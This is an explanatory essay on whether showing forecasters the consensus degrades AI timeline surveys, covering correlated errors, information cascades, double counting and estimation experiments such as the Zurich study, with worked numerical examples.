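# Does showing forecasters the consensus make AI timeline surveys less informative?

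## Why independent forecasts matter when a group is averaged

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People usually give one as a median year ("an even chance by 2035") or as probabilities for several years ("10% by 2028, 50% by 2035"). Surveys of AI researchers, standing panels of experts and public forecasting websites all collect such forecasts and publish a combined figure. Decision-makers already rely on these figures, although the methods behind them are young, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. Some collectors ask for each person's forecast without showing them earlier answers, while others let people see those answers first, and readers of the combined figure seldom hear about this difference.

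Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts of public events, has asked since August 2020 when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. At one point in 2026, the median answer of about 1,900 forecasters was 8 November 2030, with quartiles at March 2028 and October 2036. The page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has shown the community's median and quartiles in a table beside the entry form, with a blank column for the visitor's own forecast.

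Suppose a visitor to the site expects 2040. The visitor sees that the median of 1,900 people's forecasts is 2030, reasons that they probably know something, and enters 2034. That may well be a better forecast than 2040, but it reflects less of whatever led the visitor to 2040. The site's median includes the 2034 and not the 2040, so the group's forecast may get worse even if the visitor's improves.

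The consensus is a group's combined forecast, whether a mean, a median or a weighted median. It need not reflect agreement; for example, a panel split evenly between 2030 and 2060 has a mean of 2045, which no member believes. A blind forecast is one a person gives before seeing other people's forecasts on the same question. The visitor's would have been 2040. Individual accuracy is how close single forecasters come to the truth on average, and group accuracy is how close the consensus comes. If AI reaches the stated level in 2036 and two people forecast 2026 and 2046, each is off by ten years but their mean is exactly right.

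Herding means moving one's stated forecast towards those of others, so the step from 2040 to 2034 counts as herding even if it was wise. Anchoring is the narrower case in which a number shifts people's estimates by more than its evidence justifies. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, describe a standard demonstration in which an experimenter mentions the figure 400 in passing to one group and 800 to another before both guess the number of candies in the same jar. The groups' collective guesses come out far apart. Two people with identical evidence about AI would show the same effect if one answered 2033 after seeing 2030 on the screen and the other answered 2050 after seeing 2060.

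### The error of an average

Averaging forecasts helps because people err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel. Errors that forecasters share, called correlated errors, remain in the average. If every respondent overlooks the same bottleneck in chip supply, all their dates will be too early, and so will any average of them.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let each of n forecasters miss the true date by a common bias b plus a personal error that averages zero over many questions and has variance s². Let r be the correlation between the personal errors of any two forecasters. Averaging leaves b as it was. The variance of the averaged personal errors is the sum of n variance terms, each s², and n(n − 1) covariance terms, each r·s², all divided by n². Tidied up and added to the bias, this gives the expected squared error of the group's mean:

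b² + s² · (r + (1 − r)/n)

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the same expression for panels of judges in hiring and peer review. As n grows, (1 − r)/n approaches zero, but r does not change.

If 100 forecasters have no common bias, are each typically wrong by 10 years, and make uncorrelated errors, the expected squared error of their mean is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the mean is typically wrong by one year. If the correlation r between any two forecasters' errors is 0.2, the expected squared error is 100 × (0.2 + 0.008) = 20.8, and the mean is typically wrong by about 4.6 years. The effective number of independent forecasters is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which here is 4.8, so the mean of the 100 forecasts is about as accurate as the mean of five independent ones.

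| Error correlation r | Typical error, 10 forecasters | Typical error, 100 forecasters | Typical error, 1,000 forecasters | What 100 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 years | 1.0 years | 0.3 years | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 years | 3.3 years | 3.2 years | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 years | 4.6 years | 4.5 years | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 years | 5.5 years | 5.5 years | 3.3 |

The correlations in the table are realistic. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range between human forecasters. The same study measured a correlation of 0.77 between three older AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions, so consulting all three was worth about 1.2 independent opinions. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent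 to a smaller set of independent ones.

The formula assumes that every pair of forecasters has the same correlation. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) tested this simplification in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The equal-correlation model fitted the averages almost perfectly for both growth and inflation. They found that most of the gain from adding respondents came by the time there were five to ten, roughly the pattern in the table's lower rows. A large number of forecasters on a forecasting page is therefore weak evidence of precision.

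Independence has no effect on b, the bias that forecasters share. If the 100 forecasters also share a bias of eight years towards late dates, their mean is typically wrong by 8.1 years when their other errors are uncorrelated and by 9.2 years when r is 0.2. Polling another thousand people with the same bias would not reduce it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Most respondents shared this error of some 28 years, so collecting their answers without showing them the consensus could not have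 corrected it.

When a whole group's forecasts miss in the same direction on one question, the cause could be a persistent bias or a one-off surprise they all shared, and only their results over many questions can show which. Todd's review of 18 months of AI forecasts points towards bias, because superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments), AI experts and the general public all underestimated progress on one benchmark after another.

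### Where shared errors come from

Blind forecasts can still have highly correlated errors. One cause may be the unforeseeable part of the outcome, which affects every forecaster's error equally. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) shows that if this part has the same variance as the differences between forecasters, the correlation of their errors is 0.5. An export ban or a sudden breakthrough, for example, would make every existing AI timeline forecast wrong by a similar amount, even if the survey had kept its respondents apart.

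Forecasts can also be correlated because people read the same things. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model the correlation between judges as a function of five quantities, the most important of which is how strongly the clues they rely on are correlated with each other. AI forecasters draw on the same benchmark charts and company announcements, and Sarma and colleagues add that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives. Hiding the consensus therefore removes only one source of correlation.

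In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022) analysed 15,455 forecasting rounds from the economists' poll, whose participants do not know one another's predictions. The group's forecast missed by 20% on average, against about 22% for a forecaster picked at random. Although the forecasts were made separately, averaging them reduced the error by only about two percentage points. Most of the error was evidently common to the group, through bias, shared surprises or both.

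Showing forecasters the consensus adds the most error when their answers would otherwise be independent. If the display raises the correlation between answers from 0 to 0.1, the typical error of a 100-forecaster average more than triples, from 1 year to 3.3. If blind answers already correlate at 0.3, the same increase of 0.1 raises the error from 5.5 years to 6.4.

Showing forecasters the consensus also tends to reduce s, their typical individual error, because people who move towards a sensible consensus usually end up nearer the truth. Suppose it cuts s from 10 years to 7 and raises r, the correlation between their errors, from 0.2 to 0.5. The typical individual error falls by almost a third, but the error of the mean of 100 forecasts rises from 4.6 years to 5.0.

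For example, if three forecasters predict 2030, 2040 and 2050 and the event happens in 2036, their mean of 2040 misses by four years. If the first forecaster sees the consensus and switches to 2040, that person's error falls from six years to four and the other two errors stay the same, so individual accuracy improves on average. But the group's mean moves to about 2043, more than seven years late, because the first forecaster's early date no longer offsets the two late ones.

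This follows from an exact identity, usually called the diversity prediction theorem, which Reia and Fontanari set out. The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their forecasts. Before the move, that is 82.7 − 66.7 = 16. Afterwards it is 76 − 22.2 = 53.8, because the variance fell much more than the average individual error. Reia and Fontanari warn that adding variety won't necessarily make the average more accurate, since wild guesses raise the individual errors as well as the variance.

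The median of the three stays at 2040 throughout, which is an advantage of medians. The median protects less well when new forecasters join. If an early median of 2050 leads later forecasters to say 2048 when they would have said 2040, the displayed median ends near 2048 no matter how many of them join.

### Agreement, accuracy and the Brier score

Agreement among forecasters is not evidence of accuracy unless the reader has some idea of r, the correlation between their errors. In the model above, a survey reader can see the variance between forecasters, s²(1 − r), but not the error that averaging cannot remove, s²·r. Suppose 100 forecasts of an AI date have a standard deviation of five years. If the errors are uncorrelated, the mean is typically wrong by six months. If r is 0.9 and the spread is the same, the mean is typically wrong by 15 years.

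In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the longest software task, measured in skilled-human time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. By Todd's account, AI had reached three hours in April. The three groups' forecasts were close together and all too low, and one plausible reason is that they started from the same published record.

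The spread of a group's forecasts gives some information about how accurate the group is. In quarterly forecasts of US output, Reia and Fontanari found that economists disagreed more where the group's error was larger. Much of this reflects how hard the question is, since forecasts a year ahead were about four times as dispersed and three times less accurate than forecasts for the current quarter. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) finds something similar for a council of AI forecasters. It divides each error by how volatile the quantity had been beforehand and sorts the questions by disagreement into four equal groups. The scaled error is between 0.72 and 0.77 in every group. The forecasters agreed on the easy questions, and their agreement gave little information about accuracy beyond that.

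The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that AI will pass a certain test by the end of next year scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. On the 568 questions in Spiro's sample, which resolved between 2019 and 2025, the Metaculus consensus scored 0.084 and the three AI models scored between 0.161 and 0.183.

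*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) shows that the same identity applies to these scores. Two forecasters who give 60% and 90% to an event that happens score 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on average, while their mean forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The difference is the variance of the two forecasts. An experiment that reports a better average Brier score among people who saw the consensus has therefore measured individual accuracy, and the score of the group's mean forecast has to be calculated separately.

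Forecasts can also be judged on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a panel is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the AI milestones to which it gives 70% should arrive on time. Spiro's models were poorly calibrated in the middle of the scale, where events they put at about 50% happened less than half the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely milestones from unlikely ones. If three in ten milestone questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 30% to every one is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

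### What makes a timeline survey informative

A survey might be informative because its consensus lies close to the truth. How close it lies depends on bias and on r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, and showing forecasters the consensus can move it closer to the truth or further away. In an information cascade, one person after another follows earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests. This is the extreme case of a group that grows without its consensus improving.

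A reader may care more about whether the spread of answers reflects the real uncertainty. Someone planning for AI to arrive between 2028 and 2036 needs to know that the true date falls inside such ranges about as often as the stated percentages imply. Herding is especially harmful here because it narrows the visible spread whether or not the error shrinks. Averaging Arbuzov's panel of twelve judges, whose biases correlate at 0.9, reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 judges with independent biases. It also cuts the random noise to 0.29 of one judge's, which makes the panel's verdicts look firmer. The way results are published can hide the spread even when respondents didn't see the consensus. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the main survey of AI researchers usually reports a single curve, made by fitting a distribution to each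 person's answers and then combining the fits. The same curve can result from respondents who are all similarly uncertain or from two confident camps, one at 2030 and the other at 2070.

Whether a new answer adds anything to earlier ones also depends on private information, meaning what one forecaster knows that the displayed consensus does not yet contain. For example, an engineer may know that a large data centre is running a year late. If the engineer enters 2034 for that reason, the group learns something, but if the engineer copies the median of 2030, only the number of answers changes, from 1,900 to 1,901, even though 2030 may be more accurate. For this reason, a field trial on the earnings-forecasting site Estimize compared forecasts made with and without the consensus in view.

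Clemen and Winkler showed that when sources depend on one another, the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. In the analysis by Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, the ideal judges have errors that run in opposite directions. The best person to add to a group is the one who differs most from it, sometimes even over a more skilled person who thinks like the others. They also found that even a group with biased and correlated members almost always beats a member picked at random. This limits the case against showing forecasters the consensus, because the consensus may still be the best single number available even if showing it makes it worse.

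### Why AI dates are hard to score

If forecasts of human-level AI had outcomes, researchers could settle almost everything above by showing the consensus to half of a large group, waiting, and comparing the two halves' errors. But the event happens once, and the Metaculus question is scheduled to close in December 2199. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecast of artificial general intelligence has ever resolved, so nobody has a track record on it. They cite an analysis of 95 older AI predictions in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from the amateurs' and from those of predictions that had already failed.

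The wording of a question also changes what forecasters are estimating. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is far larger than any plausible effect of showing forecasters the median, so a survey that shows it can be compared with one that doesn't only if both use the same question and wording.

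Some shorter-term questions about AI have resolved, including those on benchmark scores and task lengths that Todd reviewed, and they give some evidence about forecasters' bias. But it is doubtful that skill on these questions carries over to longer-term ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on a given test next year but poorly calibrated on when machines will match humans' general abilities.

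Evidence on how showing the consensus affects accuracy therefore has to come largely from questions whose answers are already known or will be soon, such as quantities that experimenters can look up, company earnings, and political events that could happen within a year. Researchers can then measure individual and group error separately. For long-range AI dates, they can observe only behaviour, chiefly how far people move after seeing the consensus and how much the spread narrows. If the spread narrows from ten years to five, they can't tell whether the narrowing removed noise or knowledge until the date arrives.

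## Information cascades: how sensible people come to ignore their own evidence

Forecasters may stay close to a displayed consensus out of laziness, but two papers from 1992 showed that careful people can also end up copying others. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named the information cascade and calculated how often one forms and how often it is wrong. Banerjee (1992) independently reached the same idea in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In both models, copying harms the group even though it is sensible for each person.

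Eyster and Rabin (2010) retell an example of Banerjee's about two restaurants. Everyone initially thinks there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better, and each diner also has a private tip, all equally reliable. If the first diner goes to A, the second infers that the first one's tip favoured A. If the second diner's tip favours B, the two tips cancel, and the second diner chooses A because of the initial 51% belief. The second diner would therefore choose A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and reasons in the same way. Everyone eats at A, even if every tip but the first favoured B.

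### The model, person by person

In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something. The model also fits people who say in turn whether AI will reach a stated level before 2040 ("early") or after it ("late"). The two answers start out equally likely. Each person has one private signal, which is right with probability p, and sees the earlier answers but not the signals behind them. Anyone who still finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin. If p = 2/3, an "early" signal on its own makes early twice as likely as late.

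The first person has only their own signal, so they follow it. Suppose they answer "early". The second person can infer that the first person's signal was "early", and also answers "early" if their own signal agrees. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

Suppose both have said "early". The third person knows that the first answer reflects a signal, which gives odds of 2 to 1 for early. The second answer is weaker evidence, because it may have come from the coin. If the truth is early, the second person says "early" with probability 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6, and if it is late, with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The ratio is 5 to 4, so the two answers together give odds of 5 to 2 for early. If the third person's own signal is "late", the odds halve to 5 to 4, which still favours early. The third person therefore says "early" whatever the signal,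 and a cascade has begun. The fourth person learns nothing from the third person's answer and faces the same odds of 5 to 2, as does everyone after that.

If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel exactly and the third person is in the first one's position. The process then starts again with each new pair. After two people, the probabilities are:

- p(p + 1)/2 for a cascade on the right answer, which is 5/9 when p = 2/3
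- (2 − p)(1 − p)/2 for a cascade on the wrong answer, or 2/9
- p(1 − p) for no cascade yet, or 2/9

After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is (2/9)⁵, about 0.05%. In the long run, the share of queues that settle on the right answer is p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)), which here is 5/7, or about 71%. The other 29% settle permanently on the wrong one.

Someone who ignored everyone else would be right 67% of the time, so each person after the second gains a little accuracy by looking at earlier answers, but the group loses far more. The table below compares the queue with simple majority votes among people who answer without seeing anyone else's answer.

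| Accuracy of one signal | Queue settles on the right answer | Majority of 3 blind answers is right | Majority of 101 blind answers is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 65% | 98% |
| 67% | 71% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If undecided people toss a coin, three people who vote blind do better than a queue of any length. If undecided people follow their own signal instead, the queue is right 80% of the time when p = 2/3, and it takes seven blind votes to beat it.

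Someone who understands this and sees a thousand identical answers should be only 71% confident in them, because together they contain barely more evidence than the first two. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile for the same reason. If a single contrary signal of ordinary strength becomes public, the odds in the example fall from 5 to 2 to 5 to 4, and the next person's answer again depends on their private signal. They also compare the model with a version in which people see one another's signals. In that version, a long enough run of contrary signals changes the group's answer, because everyone sees each signal even when its owner follows the crowd.

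### What people did in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the model into a game with urns, which Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, still describe as the standard set-up. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it was, and each earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. When students departed from the theory, they mostly trusted their own draw too much.

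This tendency was the main finding of a later paper, *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), which pooled 13 such experiments. Participants do better to follow others as soon as their own signal is more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against their signal exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most participants did not do it.

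Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that part of this gap came from Weizsäcker's method. He had estimated the value of each choice from how the draws happened to fall, although the true odds were known. In four treatments, this implied that even the first person in the queue should bet against the signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the true odds to 30,683 decisions from a largely overlapping set of experiments. Participants followed others 60% of the time when it paid to do so, against 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and followed their own signal 92% of the time when that was right. They gave up their own signal at odds of about 1.6 to 1 against it. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also mention a single experiment with almost 20,000 decisions in which the bias nearly vanished.

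This stubbornness makes a person slightly more likely to be wrong, but it helps everyone later in the queue. Someone who says "late" after two people have said "early" reveals a "late" signal that a perfectly rational person would have kept hidden. More information should therefore come out in real queues than in the model.

### Why numerical forecasts seldom freeze

An AI forecast is usually a date or a probability, which can reveal evidence that a two-way answer hides. In the earlier example, the third person has a "late" signal after two "early" answers. On a two-way question, they would answer "early" whatever their signal. Asked for the probability of "early", they would give 56% instead of the 71% that the earlier answers support, and the next person could work out their signal from the difference. Eyster and Rabin credit In Ho Lee with showing in 1993 that when answers can take any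 value and people reason correctly, their beliefs almost surely converge on the truth.

Rounding brings some of the problem back. If people in a queue with p = 2/3 give probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points, their answers stop changing once one side leads by six signals, or odds of 64 to 1. The answers settle on the wrong side about 1.5% of the time, or about 0.2% if people answer in whole percentages. Eyster and Rabin prove more generally that the chance of a mistaken herd is roughly inversely proportional to the number of possible answers. A full cascade should therefore be rare on any question with a reasonably fine scale.

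But coarser scales can hide a lot of information once a group is large. Suppose 100 people have answered blind with a mean of 2030, and a newcomer with equally good information expects 2040 before seeing that mean. The best combined estimate gives the newcomer's date a weight of 1/101, which moves it about five weeks past 2030. If the question asks for a year, the newcomer answers 2030, as if they had copied the mean. Later newcomers would do the same, and the survey would stop gaining information even though all of them reasoned well. In practice, people tend to give their own view too much weight, which would keep some of their information in the answers.

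### Counting the same evidence twice

The reasoning so far assumes people remember that earlier forecasters also saw the forecasts before theirs. Eyster and Rabin ask what happens if people forget this and treat each answer as if it reflected only that forecaster's own evidence. The first two people are unaffected. The third counts the first person's evidence twice, once from the first answer and again from the second, which already includes it. The fourth counts it four times. Person t counts earlier person j's evidence 2^(t−1−j) times, so the tenth person counts the first person's evidence 256 times.

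In the table, six people give the probability that AI will reach some milestone by a certain date. All start from even odds, and each has private evidence worth 2 to 1. The first two have evidence in favour, and the other four have evidence against.

| Forecaster | Private evidence | Answer if all evidence counts once | Answer if each earlier forecast counts as fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for | 67% | 67% |
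| 2 | for | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | against | 67% | 80% |
| 4 | against | 50% | 94% |
| 5 | against | 33% | 99.6% |
| 6 | against | 20% | over 99.99% |

Four people in a row had reason to doubt the milestone, yet the forecast rose to near certainty. In a rational cascade confidence stays at 71%, but in this kind of herd it grows as more people join, even when they can answer on a fine scale.

In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, private signals ranged from worthless to almost decisive. In about 11% of the queues that double counted, people ended up sure of the wrong answer. Among rational people, only 0.2% of those in tenth place gave the truth a probability of 5% or less. Eyster and Rabin also show that if the forecasts in a long run of double counters stay above 90% without ever reaching 99%, the event more likely than not won't happen, since only steady contrary evidence could have held the forecasts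 down. *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) closed a gap in their proof that such queues always end in certainty.

In the same set-up, seeing earlier forecasts makes individuals more accurate but the group less reliable. Forecasters who used only their own signal would have a Brier score of 0.167 (lower is better), while those far back in a queue of double counters score about 0.11. The mean of a very large number of blind forecasts also scores about 0.11, but it is on the right side of 50% every time. Forecasters far back in the queue are certain and wrong in one run out of nine, and their final answers give no way to identify those runs. If the penalty rose with the fourth power of the error instead of its square, the double counters would do worse than somebody who always answered 50%.

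### Do people really double count?

The best direct test is a 2018 experiment by Eyster and colleagues, who gave each of 168 students at University College London a private number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 simulated coin flips. Students saw all earlier entries and then entered their best estimate of the sum of their own number and those of all the students before them. Closer estimates earned higher payments.

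In one version, participants took turns one at a time, so the correct method was to add their own number to the latest entry. Three-quarters did this. Most of the rest counted earlier numbers more than once, which did mild damage. Participants earned 76% of the maximum, compared with the 71% they would have earned if everyone had ignored the others.

In the other version, four students moved at a time. Each second-round entry already includes all four first-round numbers, so adding the four second-round entries counts the first round four times. A student in the third round should add the second-round entries and subtract three times the sum of the first-round ones. Eyster and colleagues estimate that students made subtractions of this kind about 35% of the time in the third round and 10% in later rounds. On average, their entries counted some early numbers as many as 19.6 times, and most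 games ended with estimates at least ten times too extreme. Students would have earned substantially more by ignoring everyone else and entering their own number.

Some evidence goes against double counting. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021), people stated in turn what they thought a good was worth, after seeing the earlier statements and a private signal. Their answers fitted a model in which people trust their own signal too much and did not fit double counting. Field data in *Treasure Hunt*, on how information spreads through conversations, also fit a model in which people keep track of where news came from better than one in which they count it again each time they hear it.

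These results conflict less than they seem to. When people answer one at a time, the latest forecast already reflects the earlier ones, so relying on it is simple and nearly right. Double counting did serious harm where several forecasts drew on the same earlier ones and avoiding it required an unintuitive subtraction. Eyster and Rabin note that double counting disappears if each person sees only the previous person's answer.

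### How close AI surveys come to the model

On a website that collects forecasts over several years and shows the current median, people answer in sequence after seeing earlier answers, which is the central feature of the model. Visitors see one combined number, so they may not double count earlier forecasts themselves. The consensus calculation can still double count them, because it treats each new forecast as a separate opinion even if half of it came from the displayed median.

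Suppose a site shows a running mean, and its first ten forecasters are eight years too late on average. If the next 990 answer without seeing the mean and are unbiased on average, the error of the mean shrinks to about a month. If each of them moves halfway from a private estimate towards the displayed mean, the error is still about ten months, and if they move four-fifths of the way, it is more than three years. The later forecasters all use their own evidence, but when they also move towards the mean, the first ten keep much of their influence over the group of a thousand.

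Round numbers and missing reasons make the problem worse. If respondents favour years such as 2030 and 2040, a private reason to expect a delay of a year or two may not change their answers. If a date comes without an explanation, the next person cannot tell whether it reflects new evidence or an earlier forecast. Written reasons move a survey closer to the version of the model in which people see each other's signals, provided that people give their own reasons rather than repeat ones they have read.

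Other features of AI forecasting work against cascades. Respondents to a blind survey can't see one another's answers, although they may have read earlier results. People can usually revise a forecast, and new AI systems arrive often enough to disturb any agreement that rests on little evidence. Forecasters also differ in what they know. Eyster and Rabin cite a result by Smith and Sørensen that if some people have very strong private evidence, one of them will eventually overturn a mistaken herd of rational people. An engineer with inside knowledge of a training run could do this in an AI survey, but only if later forecasters can see that the dissenting answer came from someone who knew more than they did.

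Everyone in these models is trying only to be right. A scoring rule that rewards copying the displayed forecast, as some platforms' rules may, would add a reason to follow it that has nothing to do with evidence.

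## Estimation experiments: what changes when people see the group's answer

The cascade models describe what careful people would do after seeing others' answers, and experiments with factual questions measure what people actually do. Most later work responds to an experiment reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011).

### The Zurich experiment

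The researchers recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich and seated them in separate cubicles, twelve to a session. Each student answered six numerical questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. The researchers chose questions whose answers students would know roughly but not exactly. Students gave five estimates in a row for each question and learned the right answer only after the fifth. Every estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, and estimates within 20% or 40% earned less, so students earned nothing extra for agreeing with one another.

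In the control condition, students saw only their own last estimate between rounds. In the second condition they also saw the mean of the group's twelve estimates from the previous round, and in the third they saw all twelve estimates and a chart of how each had changed. Every session used each condition for two of its six questions, which gave 24 group results per condition.

Most first guesses were too low and a few were far too high. The true number of assaults in 2006 was 9,272, but the median guess was 4,000 and the mean was 135,051. Lorenz and colleagues therefore scored each group by its geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, so that a guess ten times too high counts as much as one ten times too low. The group's geometric mean was closer to the truth than a student's own first guess in 77% of cases, compared with only 21% for the ordinary mean.

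The variance of the estimates fell sharply over the five rounds when students saw the group's mean or individual answers, but barely changed in the control condition. The group's error fell only slightly, mainly when students saw the mean, and the fall was statistically significant in only some tests.

The second finding is that the truth lay closer to the edge of the group's range when students saw other answers. The researchers measured this by counting the estimates on whichever side of the truth had fewer. A score of 6 means that six students guessed too low and six too high, while 0 means that all twelve missed in the same direction. The score was about one point lower when students saw other answers, and the drop was larger for those who saw the mean.

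A hypothetical example with AI dates shows the same effect. Suppose twelve people forecast 2030, 2032, 2034 and so on to 2052, and the event happens in 2035. Three forecasts are too early and nine too late, so the score is 3. Everyone then sees the mean of 2041 and moves halfway towards it. The forecasts now run from mid-2035 to mid-2046, so the true date lies outside the range. The group's mean still misses by six years, but the root-mean-square error of the individual forecasts has fallen from 9.1 years to 6.9.

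The third finding was that students' confidence rose significantly more when they had seen others' answers than in the control condition, even though the group's estimate had hardly improved. Students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after the first and last estimates.

The experiment could not measure calibration directly, because a rating on a six-point scale does not correspond to a probability. A well-calibrated person becomes more confident only to the extent that their answer has become more likely to be right. Some of the students' extra confidence was justified, because their own errors shrank as they moved towards the group. But people may judge their accuracy by how closely they agree. In the example with dates, the spread of the forecasts halves while the typical individual error falls by only a quarter. A forecaster who halved their own range to match the spread would be overconfident,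 and so would a reader who took the spread as a measure of the group's uncertainty. Lorenz and colleagues found that the harm was smaller on easier questions and among students who were already confident.

### Farrell's objection and the reply

Later the same year, Farrell (2011) reanalysed the same data in a letter, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*. He calculated what students would have earned before and after seeing one another's answers and showed that individuals did better afterwards. He also argued that their confidence rose along with their rewards.

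In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) accepted that individual error had fallen. They said the diversity prediction theorem made this predictable, since the variance had fallen while the group's error stayed about the same. They added that students learned their rewards only after stating their confidence, so the rewards could not have caused that confidence. They worried about an outside decision-maker who consults a team of confident experts and assumes that the truth lies in the middle of their answers, when it may lie at the edge. They called this "collective tunnel vision".

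The two sides measured different things, and the data support both. Seeing other answers made the group's range less trustworthy but left its average about as accurate as before. The original title overstates the result if readers take it to mean that the average got worse.

### Discussion and equal influence

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that people needed to hear reasons as well as see numbers. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In one condition, students answered every question twice on their own. In the other two, they answered alone, saw a table of the first estimates from their group of eight to ten, discussed the question by online chat for 90 seconds, and answered again. One of these discussion conditions paid students for individual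 accuracy and the other for the accuracy of the group's median, which made no systematic difference.

After discussion, students' second estimates were significantly closer to the truth on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice without discussion did not improve on any. Among students paid for their own accuracy, the median error on the height of the tallest building (2,723 feet) fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148 after discussion. But the same students' median error on the share of Americans who own a pet rose from 23 percentage points to 25.

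Gürçay and colleagues concluded that groups who talked also gave better combined estimates than people working alone. Most of their tests compare individual participants' errors, though, and those would be expected to shrink when opinions converge, as happened here on more than 80% of the questions. They also found benefits when they reanalysed the Zurich data with their own tests and measure of error, and saw no conflict between the two experiments.

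They also reported no systematic rise in confidence, but they measured confidence by asking students how many others in the group would do worse on the question. Everyone in a group can become surer of their answer without anyone expecting to rank higher, so this result doesn't rule out the effect that Lorenz and colleagues found with an absolute scale.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether it matters who sees whose answers. They randomly assigned people to networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a dish. In the equal networks, the same number of people saw each person's answer. In the centralised networks, everyone saw one person's answer. A control group revised its estimates without seeing any answers. The average estimate became more accurate in the equal networks.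 In the centralised networks, the result depended on whether the central person was right, and the group's accuracy fell overall.

Their explanation is that accurate people revise less. If everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards the mean, the mean would not change. When people with poor estimates move a larger fraction of the way than people with good ones, the mean shifts towards the good estimates. In the table, three people forecast 2034, 2036 and 2050, and the event happens in 2036.

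| What people do after seeing the others | New forecasts | Mean | Group's error | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind forecasts) | 2034, 2036, 2050 | 2040 | 4 years | 5.3 years |
| All move halfway to the mean | 2037, 2038, 2045 | 2040 | 4 years | 4.0 years |
| The two best move a tenth of the way, the worst moves half | 2034.6, 2036.4, 2045 | 2038.7 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
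| All move halfway to the best forecaster | 2035, 2036, 2043 | 2038 | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| All move halfway to the worst forecaster | 2042, 2043, 2050 | 2045 | 9 years | 9.0 years |

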